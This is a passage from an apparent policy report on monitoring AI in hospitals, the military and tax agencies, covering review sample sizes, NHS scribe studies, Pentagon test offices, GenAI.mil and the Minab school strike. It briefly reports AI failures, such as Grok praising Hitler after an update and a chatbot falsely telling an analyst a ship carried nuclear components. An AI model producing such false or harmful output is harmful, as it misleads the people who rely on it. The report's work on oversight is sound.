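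A higher threshold for investigating reduces false alarms but makes the hospital slower to notice real problems. If clinicians check 300 drafts a month and 1% normally contain a serious error, they will find three a month on average. If the hospital investigates whenever they find six or more, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the hospital has a 55% chance of noticing in any given month, so it will probably find out within two months. Raising the threshold to eight errors would cut false alarms to about one in seven years, but the hospital would then take four months on average to notice the doubling.

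### How many notes someone has to read

A hospital that finds no errors in the notes it reviews can conclude only that errors are probably rare. If 1% of notes had a serious error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hospital that finds no serious errors in 300 notes can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, with no failures in *n* reviewed cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one note in 10,000 contains a particular dangerous error, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 notes without finding that error.

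Comparing two versions takes even more reading. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors from 1.0% to 1.2%. In a service that produces ten million notes a year, that would mean 20,000 more notes with serious errors. Clinicians would have to review about 43,000 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase with a standard statistical test, which accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

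| Rise in the error rate | Notes to review from each version | Hours for each version, at five minutes a note |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.0% to 1.2% | About 43,000 | 3,600 |
| From 1.0% to 1.5% | About 7,800 | 650 |
| From 1.0% to 2.0% | About 2,300 | 190 |
| From 1.0% to 5.0% | About 280 | 24 |

The hospital in the example would produce 43,000 notes in a little over four months. Reading them at five minutes each would take two full-time clinicians about a year, and the other version's notes would take as long again. Each note would take longer if the reviewer had to listen to a 20-minute consultation. The hospital would therefore be short of reviewers' time rather than data. A hospital can realistically detect a doubling of the error rate by itself, but it will almost certainly miss a small rise.

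A guide from the University of Pennsylvania describes human grading as the current standard practice but very labour-intensive. It adds that a model may answer questions about diabetes well but do badly on heart disease. A hospital that wants a separate error rate for each clinic needs a full sample from each.

### Automated reviewers

A second model could do much of the reading. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* describes a tool called DocLens, which checks AI summaries against summaries written by experts. A person or a model breaks both summaries into separate facts, and the tool measures how many of the expert's facts the AI summary includes. This is a sensible way to look for omissions, but experts still have to write the summaries used for comparison.

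Other automated reviewers could screen every note and pass the suspicious ones to clinicians. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of the notes with serious errors and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 notes, 100 of them faulty, it would flag 90 faulty notes and 495 sound ones. Clinicians could check all 585 in about 49 hours, whereas reading all 10,000 would take more than 800.

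The saving in clinicians' time is just as large when comparing versions. To detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, the software would have to screen about 47,000 notes from each version, but clinicians would read only the roughly 2,800 it flagged, which would take about 230 hours instead of 3,600.

However, the comparison works only if the reviewer catches the same share of each version's errors, and newer models may make subtler mistakes. If the reviewer caught only 75% of the new version's errors, it would find 90 of the 120 faulty notes in every 10,000. That is the same number it found before the update, so the hospital would wrongly conclude that the error rate had not changed.

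Clinicians could test the reviewer by reading some of the notes it passed, but in this example only about one in 1,000 of those contains a serious error, so they would again have to read thousands. They could instead plant known errors in accurate notes and count how many the reviewer finds. This takes much less work, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the scribe or the reviewer changed.

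### Updates that reset the count

If clinicians have read 3,000 of an AI scribe's notes without finding a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 0.1%. When the supplier then updates the scribe, the hospital has reviewed no notes from the version it is now using. The earlier result still gives some reason for optimism, since most updates probably change little, but it no longer supports a bound of 0.1%. A hospital that reviews 300 notes a month and receives an update every month cannot get the bound below 1% for any version.

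The hospital could ask the supplier to keep the same version for a few months. This would make measurement easier but would also delay improvements, including fixes for known errors.

Running both versions on the same recordings, as in the Ontario and VHA tests, is more efficient. Suppose the new version corrects errors in 0.2% of notes and introduces new ones in 0.4%, raising the share of notes with errors from 1.0% to 1.2%. The hospital would need about 12,000 recordings to detect the increase, and clinicians could concentrate on those where the two notes differ in substance. But the hospital would have to keep the recordings, and scribes are normally designed to store them only temporarily. Patients might reasonably object to a hospital storing thousands of private conversations, so it would probably need to ask for their consent.

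### What the NHS has measured about scribes

On 16 January 2026, NHS England launched a national registry of 19 suppliers of AI scribes. Suppliers certify their own compliance with the registry's standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection. The announcement, NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), mentions no shared accuracy test like the one Ontario ran, and leaves each NHS body to buy a scribe under its own procedures.

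The main evidence in the announcement comes from a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The hospital's innovation unit, GOSH DRIVE, ran it at nine sites, including GP practices, an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service, between May 2024 and April 2025. The unit's report, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 17,452 patient encounters that used one scribe, made by TORTUS, the company whose guardrails went through the AI Airlock.

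Observers were present for only 1,068 of these encounters. At five "core" sites, they watched 104 clinicians work first without the scribe and then with it. They used a timing app to record when each clinician was talking to or examining the patient, typing, or reading the screen. The other 16,384 encounters count towards the total mainly because clinicians used the scribe in them. Those clinicians filled in surveys or gave interviews, and two of the sites collected extra data on time and activity.

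The median share of the appointment spent on direct care, when the clinician's attention was fully on the patient, rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. Appointments became about 8% shorter, and clinicians reported less mental effort. In the emergency department, they saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

NHS England overstated the result when it told the public that the technology had been "proven" to give clinicians nearly a quarter more time with patients. The *share* of the appointment spent on direct care rose by nearly a quarter, but the appointment also got shorter. In a 20-minute appointment, direct care would rise from 14 minutes to about 16, an increase of roughly 13%, which is still a real benefit.

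The study was not randomised, and every clinician worked without the scribe first and then with it. Some of the change could reflect clinicians getting used to being observed, or other changes at the site over the same months. The observers also knew when the scribe was on. These problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large shift in direct care, but they make its exact size uncertain.

There is much less evidence about errors. In earlier phases, the unit had tried to measure the quality of notes with a checklist for clinical letters. In 48 simulated consultations, the share of notes rated good or very good rose from 43% to 100% with the scribe. In the next phase, 11 clinicians used it in real clinics, and the checklist showed no consistent improvement. The unit suggests this isn't surprising, because clinicians had checked and authorised every letter before the raters saw it.

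The raters in that phase also disagreed so much that the unit replaced scoring with clinician surveys and interviews about quality in the nine-site study. As a result, the largest NHS study of scribes has no error rate. Dropping an unreliable measure was reasonable, but raters might well have agreed more on a narrower question, such as whether the note contained the right drug and dose. If clinicians had checked the drafts from all 1,068 observed encounters and found no serious errors, the NHS could have put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the serious error rate.

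The interviews in the earlier phase produced some safety evidence. Some clinicians complained that the scribe had trouble with complex medical details and non-Western names.

The study also shows that a public buyer can control which version of a product its sites use. TORTUS kept improving its product throughout the study, but each site stayed on one version while it took part. This makes before-and-after comparisons within a site easier to interpret, but differences between sites could come from the version, the patients or the staff.

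NHS England says it sponsored the study, and it now promotes the technology. Shankar Sridharan, a member of the evaluation team, was also NHS England's national clinical lead for AI. TORTUS supplied the scribe under a collaboration that began in 2023, and Great Ormond Street describes the company as a partner. The York Health Economics Consortium independently analysed the emergency department's data. Both the buyer and the supplier had an interest in the results. That doesn't make the timings wrong, but an outside team would have been better placed to decide what to measure.

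Oxford University Hospitals tested four scribes between July and November 2025, which could have allowed a more informative comparison, but the headline findings are again about time and satisfaction. According to Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026), 87% of users saved time on administration, and almost 70% rated the quality of dictation as excellent or good. Users' ratings help a hospital choose between products, but they can't reveal errors that the users failed to notice.

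The same pattern appears in the wider research. The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding a national evaluation of scribes in the NHS, and its first phase reviewed the existing evidence. *Ambient voice technology in health care*, by two members of the team (Shand and Morris, 2026), reports that studies consistently find less time spent on documentation but rarely look at safety or patients' experience. Even measures with the same name, such as "time in notes", have different definitions in different studies.

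Shand and Morris also question what the saved minutes are worth. A clinician who saves two minutes per consultation may have a less exhausting day rather than see more patients. Great Ormond Street's report projects £658 million a year in extra capacity if every emergency doctor in England used a scribe. It assumes that doctors could spend 80% of the saved time seeing more patients. If Shand and Morris are right, the share may be much lower unless departments change how they schedule their work.

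The second phase will examine how staff at several NHS sites use scribes, how staff and patients experience them, and whether the expected benefits appear. As of May 2026, the Nuffield Trust's *RSET projects*, a list of the evaluation team's work, still listed this study as planned, and no results seem to have come out by early December. The stated aims don't specifically include counting errors in notes, though adding a count would cost fairly little with several sites already taking part.

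### Continuous monitoring in Leeds

Leeds Teaching Hospitals has tried something closer to the full procedure, for software that reads medical images. It worked with Newton's Tree, a company that sells monitoring to hospitals, to pilot a system that tracks AI products from several suppliers. The system displayed measurements within 20 seconds of each AI output. Radiologists also regularly reviewed cases and compared their own readings with the AI's.

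Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports two problems that a developer would struggle to see. The system detected patterns of image artefacts (distortions in the scans), which staff could then deal with at their source. It also showed more "automation bias" at one site than elsewhere, with clinicians accepting the AI's output too readily.

Automation bias is hard to establish from routine data. Radiologists may agree with the software more often at one site because they are less careful, or because the software is more accurate there. To tell the difference, the hospital has to count how often the first radiologist accepted the AI's result in cases where an independent reading shows it was wrong. Newton's Tree doesn't report this count, the number of cases the radiologists reviewed, or any error rates. Its chief executive wrote the article, which argues that hospitals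 need this kind of monitoring. The pilot is reasonable evidence that continuous monitoring is technically feasible in a working hospital, but it provides very little evidence of how well the monitored products perform.

The products in Leeds were also specialised image-reading tools rather than frontier models. Monitoring is easier to start in radiology because the hospital keeps the image, so a second expert can examine exactly what the software examined. An AI scribe's output can't be checked this way once the recording is deleted.

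### Who is responsible for monitoring

In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government had assessed the support that clinicians get for monitoring new AI tools. Baroness Merron (2026) replied for the health department in *NHS: Artificial Intelligence* that it had not carried out "a single, centralised assessment". She said that local NHS organisations are responsible for monitoring, within national rules and guidance.

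It makes sense to give local organisations this job because they know their patients and can switch a tool off quickly. But few of them could read 43,000 notes per version. If 100 hospitals shared the work, each would read about 430, which would take 36 hours. In practice they would need to read somewhat more, because notes from the same hospital tend to be similar. They would also have to use the same version of the tool and the same definition of a serious error, and send their results to someone who could combine them. Shand and Morris found that studies currently don't even measure time in the same way.

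NHS England has started to write common guidance. Its *Draft LLM Evaluation and Monitoring Framework v0.2.2* divides the monitoring of language models into three groups of questions: whether a model still does what it was designed for, whether staff are using it responsibly, and what a hospital can measure in numbers. It emphasises practical matters, such as how often to review each aspect and what action should follow. This is the right emphasis, because a dashboard is of little use if nobody has decided which results require action. However, the framework is labelled a prototype and isn't NHS policy, so no hospital has to follow it.

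Some patients would like more central control. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) describes a consultation with 41 members of the public, many of whom wanted regular audits and spot checks of scribes. They also thought the NHS, rather than the suppliers, should be responsible for the quality of its records. Newton's Tree commissioned the consultation and would benefit from more monitoring, so the findings warrant some caution.

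### The National Commission's recommendations

The most important proposals come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up in September 2025. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main recommendation on monitoring is that AI medical devices should be monitored continuously in real-world use throughout their working life, instead of being approved once at the start.

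The Commission also proposed staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, which the regulator would relax as evidence of safety accumulated. The scheme could make hospitals a regular source of safety evidence, because a supplier would need their results to get full authorisation. But the regulator would have to decide how much evidence is enough, since a few hundred cases without a failure would rule out only fairly common failures.

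HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports a further recommendation that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out each side's risk controls, partly so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after a product goes live. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a process for disclosing any decline. The public could search for safety information about a specific device, including any adverse incidents. If these reports name the product and version, other hospitals could learn far more from them than from the anonymous scores in the Ontario and VHA tests.

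The commissioners had also discussed how to handle updates. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026), they agreed on the need to consider building monitoring into predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will manage them safely. A plan could, for example, require the manufacturer to run each new version on a fixed set of recordings before hospitals receive it. Hospitals would then have a starting point when their own count goes back to zero.

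The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Most of the first steps are further documents. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and the government promised a full timetable by spring 2027 (Patient Safety Learning, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026). The government will only "explore" staged authorisation for now. The next phase of the AI Airlock, which is open for applications, will focus on monitoring products after sale (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

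Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that supported the Commission's research, said the real test, more than regulation, would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. The review hours calculated above suggest that she is right to worry. A duty to monitor won't produce much evidence unless someone pays clinicians to read the notes, or to check the software that reads them.

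The new rules may not apply to many scribes. The Commission's monitoring proposal covers medical devices, but HTN cites MHRA guidance that products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review don't count as devices. A scribe that only summarises could therefore escape continuous monitoring, even if it leaves a blood thinner out of a summary. The Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device, and the MHRA plans to begin consulting in 2027 on which AI products should qualify.

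## Independent testing in the military

In most of the NHS examples, the organisations that check AI scribes have also chosen them or urged others to buy them. The US military has kept these jobs apart since 1983, when Congress created an office to oversee the testing of new weapons. Congress was responding to problems with the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle, which fell short of its requirements for weight, water operations and the number of soldiers it could carry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The Army didn't fully develop a test programme until work on the vehicle was far along.

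### How operational testing works

Engineers first test whether a new system meets its technical specification, which the military calls developmental testing. Operational testing asks whether ordinary troops can do their jobs with the system. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". For example, a radio could pass every laboratory test but fail an operational test because soldiers wearing gloves can't work the controls.

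The armed services run most of these tests. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks each plan beforehand, including whether it has enough trials. It then checks that the service followed the plan and that the data support the service's conclusions.

The law protects the Director's independence. The president appoints a civilian to the post, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The Director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. The Director can take concerns directly to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval, and can't be put in charge of developmental testing, so the office doesn't judge its own work.

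The services must report their results to the Director, admit the Director's observers to tests and open their records. The Director sends Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version if needed (summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*). A related section bars a contractor's employees from running operational tests on a system they worked on, and tests based only on computer simulation don't count as operational tests (PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*). Similar rules would have prevented Ontario from letting suppliers of AI scribes produce their test notes unobserved.

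Test results can also hold up a sale. CounselStack's *10 U.S.C. Chapter 307* reproduces the wording in force until 2011, under which a major weapons programme could not go beyond low-rate production until it had completed initial operational testing. A supplier hoping for a large order therefore had a strong reason to fix the problems testers found.

### Whether general-purpose models fall within the remit

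The legal definition covers weapons, equipment and munitions for use in combat. It arguably includes a language model that helps officers choose targets, but clearly excludes a chatbot that drafts job descriptions. The office also has some discretion because, according to its official page, it designates the programmes it oversees. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) applies to services as well as systems, so buying a model by subscription would not in itself exempt it.

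The main obstacle is that the office has no procedure for testing such models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled systems but excludes generative AI until test methods mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The manual would normally cover a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage, but not a language model that summarises intelligence reports about the same vehicles.

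Much of the manual would suit language models. It requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must represent real operations, include erroneous inputs and unfamiliar conditions, and grow over time. Testers must assess the people and the software together, and measure how often the system performs unintended tasks.

The requirement that independent data not overlap with training data would be much harder to meet for a frontier model, because outsiders can't check a vast, unpublished training set. Testers would have to write new cases or use classified ones that the developer could not have obtained. Scoring a summary is also harder than scoring whether a program recognises a tank, because a summary can be wrong in many ways. The Pentagon's research and engineering office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*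 that the necessary methods and tools are "still emerging".

The UK Ministry of Defence has broader rules but less independence. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers AI across the department and makes senior officers in each part of it responsible for compliance, but those officers work for the organisations that want to use the tools. The ministry can also change the directive without asking Parliament, because it is departmental policy, whereas only Congress can change the American Director's legal powers.

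### The cuts of May 2025

The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, can still shrink the office without a change in the law. In late May 2025 he ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the office previously had about 94 staff, plus 100 to 200 contractors.

Hegseth argued that the office performed redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that the change would return the office to its statutory role and place more trust in the services. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed. He told the magazine that the office's scope had grown and that scaling it back "might make some sense", though he valued its work and its reputation in Congress as an honest broker.

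William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, replied that programme managers and manufacturers may not admit that their own testing was inadequate. He doubted that the services' own testers had the influence to get a problem fixed, whereas Congress and the press read the Director's annual report. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, said the cuts were appealing because without testers no failures would be found, and predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission.

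Zacharias conceded that the office did many things the law doesn't specify, such as promoting new testing technologies. Generative AI needs this kind of work, which is especially at risk under an order to eliminate non-statutory functions.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Their office also had trouble getting test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

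The office also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its 2025 oversight list after the order, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. GAO counted 106 civilians in post before the cuts, which is higher than the magazine's figure. The shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff. On GAO's figures, the office went from about 1.6 programmes per civilian to 2.8, assuming that it added no programmes.

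GAO's evidence concerns the risk of missed flaws, and doesn't identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the old office would have caught. The staff it interviewed also had reasons to dislike the cuts. But an auditor would find it hard to detect a flaw a year later if nobody had documented it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of programmes on the middle tier, a faster buying route that staff feared the services could use to avoid some tests. It also raised the need for a Pentagon repository of test data, since the office had been relying on one run by a contractor.

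### GenAI.mil and the testing around it

While the testing office shrank, the Pentagon gave nearly its whole workforce access to frontier models through GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. The portal opened in December 2025 and had about 1.5 million users by mid-June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

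The Pentagon had received advice on testing before the launch. Task Force Lima, which it set up in August 2023 to study generative AI, warned about hallucinations, security weaknesses and limited test techniques. The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), recommends embedding test teams in pilot projects and using the technology only where it is well suited. It also assigns the CDAO to find new test methods in coordination with DOT&E. But the summary urges rapid pilots and faster approvals too, so the department could follow much of its advice without doing much testing.

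The CDAO has also published test guidelines for AI models. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls them detailed but notes that they lack a repository of tests based on military work. Its search of research papers found that studies of AI benchmarks had grown from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, with only about 2% related to defence. Most of those concerned cyberattacks and biosecurity, so they reveal little about whether a model can summarise an intelligence report.

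In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the companies' models, a defence official replied that it would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping, and declined to elaborate (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed. She argued that military and safety-critical systems have always needed an independent assessment to substantiate suppliers' claims. From published results, she thought the models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military work. She may be right, but too few public benchmarks cover such work to settle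 the question.

Khlaaf also challenged the idea that office tasks are safe to experiment with. Small errors in administrative work can accumulate and reach the people who make operational decisions. A model's answers can also change when the supplier revises its standing instructions, as when xAI's Grok praised Hitler after an update. A test before the update would not have predicted this, so she is arguing for repeated as well as independent testing.

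Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more enthusiastic about experiments. He still wanted the government to test models itself before relying on them in operations, and to combine its results with the companies' own. When he ran the centre, he discussed testing with journalists while withholding sensitive details, and he told DefenseScoop, "I owe it to people to talk about this." He also said access to the models' weights would allow the government to do much more. An Anthropic official told the publication that the company doesn't share its models' weights.

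ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. Such testing can establish whether a product protects data on a military network, but not how often it gets facts wrong.

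Work done on the portal would be fairly easy to check. According to The Next Web, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that drafting a report to Congress now takes five hours of staff time instead of 200. If a report contains 300 factual claims and an analyst needs two minutes to compare each with its source, a full check takes ten hours, which still leaves 185 of the 195 hours saved. Checking a random sample of reports this way would give the department an error rate to publish alongside its user counts. Congress would have a direct interest in that error rate because it relies on these reports to oversee the department.

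Agents are harder to test comprehensively. Personnel built more than 100,000 of them in under five weeks with Gemini's Agent Designer, including some that review images and draft after-action reports. Each can have its own instructions, so testing Gemini alone would not show how they behave. The CDAO could pick 300 agents at random and give each a realistic task. If none failed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the agents would fail such a test.

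### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays the fullest account so far, a Bloomberg investigation based on what officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said.

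American databases listed the compound as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the neighbouring base. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Officers entered the outdated listing, along with other candidates, into Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, which recommended the compound as a target for the first day.

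Maven combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In the first 24 hours of the war, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, roughly one every 86 seconds.

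The officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records. It isn't clear why they thought it would. The department's teams for reducing civilian harm had also shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and none of them reviewed the site before the strike.

Other accounts blame the software less. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame people and old data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI-supported systems in the war largely worked as programmed.

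These accounts are compatible, because a program can meet its specification and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it does something it doesn't. Developmental testing can easily miss this problem, which operational testing with typical users is meant to find. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues similarly that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but moved it into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

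An experiment could measure how much Maven affects users' vigilance. CSIS recommends "uplift studies", which compare the same task with and without AI. Testers could plant outdated records in a set of target files, give the files to two groups of analysts under the same time pressure, and let only one group use Maven. If analysts caught 80% of the outdated records without Maven and 60% with it, the test would need about 80 planted records per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some analysts were much more careful than others.

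Claude's role in the strike is even harder to establish. In March, the technology news site Futurism cited New York Times sources who said that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times also reported that investigators were examining whether any AI model was to blame. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

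Investigators would need a log of every request to Claude that involved the Minab record, because without one even honest witnesses could disagree about the model's role. The log would need to include the model version, its sources, its answer and what the officers did next. Investigators could then rerun the process without Claude to see whether the school was still selected as a target. If it was, the model probably made little difference, although a confident summary could still have discouraged an officer from checking.

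The Pentagon has published none of this. It opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March. By July, CNN was reporting that a related intelligence review had been delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold it until after the November elections. The report was still unreleased in late November, more than three weeks after the vote.

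In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

### What can get past secrecy

Evidence from the Minab strike has already led Palantir to add features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had caught some anomalies. They could save lives, but outsiders cannot judge how well they work without knowing how many outdated records they miss.

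Frontier developers may learn less than Palantir did. Google employees who opposed classified military work pointed out that their company can't monitor how its AI is used on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. When a model fails on such a network, its developer may hear about it only if the military decides to report it.

The public has learned most of what it knows about military AI through leaks and court cases. While defending Elon Musk's data centre in a federal lawsuit, the Trump administration disclosed that it had used Grok in strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). Torpey describes a chatbot that falsely told a special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. Like incident reports, these accounts can't show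 how often a failure happens, and the people who disclose them choose what to leave out.

The military could share much more without giving away operational secrets.

| Evidence | Who could use it | A form that protects secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates in unclassified office work | The public, other agencies and developers | Published rates, with the method and model version |
| A model failure on a classified network | The developer and other buyers | An invented case that reproduces the failure |
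| Operational tests of a targeting system | Congress, and the public in part | A classified report with an unclassified verdict |
| The causes of a mistaken strike | Congress, the public and the victims' families | A redacted account of who and what contributed |

Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold results such as error rates. GenAI.mil handles sensitive material, but the share of its summaries that contain an error reveals nothing about that material. The military could also replace a real case with an invented one that resembles it, as a hospital could to protect a patient's record, but an officer who knows the secrets would have to check that the invented case doesn't expose them.

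Test results for a targeting system are harder to publish, because a detailed list of its failures could help an enemy exploit them. The public would have to accept a verdict without seeing the data or the full method, which makes the tester's independence more important. A short statement from a Director who answers to Congress and had no part in buying the system deserves more trust than the same statement from the programme's managers, provided the Director has enough expert staff to check the work. Congress could start by requiring the Director to report each year which AI systems used in targeting had been through an operational test, and whether the test included the language models inside them.

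## Tax and benefits agencies: checking AI against known outcomes

Tax and benefits agencies could check an AI system's output against the millions of official answers they hold, from caseworkers' decisions to tribunal rulings, but some of these answers are more reliable than others.

Officials' final decisions are the most plentiful known outcomes. They are weak evidence if the officials had read the AI's output first, because the comparison then mostly shows how often officials agreed with the AI. An appeal is more useful because someone new examines the case. But appeals come only from people who believe they lost out and have the time and confidence to complain, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too generous.

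Random audits avoid both problems. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs a National Research Program that examines a sample of returns chosen to represent taxpayers in general. The IRS's inspector general, TIGTA, explains in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that these audits give a statistically valid picture of who complies. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reviews random samples of benefit claims to estimate fraud and error. The results aren't perfect, because auditors can miss well-hidden income, but the samples include cases that no official or program had flagged as suspicious.

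### Why flagged cases hide a model's misses

Suppose a model screens 100,000 claims and flags 1,000 as probably wrong. Officials check those 1,000 and find errors in 600. That 60% success rate is compatible with two very different situations.

| | Few missed errors | Many missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 700 | 2,000 |
| Errors among the 1,000 flagged claims | 600 | 600 |
| Errors among the 99,000 other claims | 100 | 1,400 |
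| Share of all errors that the model caught | 86% | 30% |
| Errors expected in 1,000 random unflagged claims | 1 | 14 |

Officials who check only flagged claims find the same 600 errors however many the model missed. If they also check 1,000 unflagged claims at random and find 14 errors, they can estimate that the model missed about 1,400 errors and caught about 30% of the total. With a sample of this size, the true share caught could be between about 20% and 44%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out 86%.

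The drawback of the random check is that about 986 of those 1,000 people would have to answer questions despite having made no error. But an agency that skips the check and retrains the model only on flagged cases may make matters worse, because the model learns more about the errors it already finds and nothing about those it misses.

Tax returns in a research sample can have different chances of selection, but the agency has to know those chances. A return with a one-in-50 chance stands for 50 returns in the estimate, and one with a one-in-1,000 chance stands for 1,000. Without a record of the chances, nobody could reliably estimate results for the population from the sample, so documentation matters when software helps choose it. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that GAO found the IRS had piloted AI to select research audits without fully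 documenting its sampling models.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Outside researchers have used IRS records to find a racial disparity in audits that the agency's routine figures didn't show. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it does not observe taxpayers' race or use it to choose audits.

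Stanford University researchers got access to tax records through the government. In 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* describes how Treasury economists then worked with the Stanford team, which analysed more than 148 million anonymised returns and about 780,000 audits for tax year 2014.

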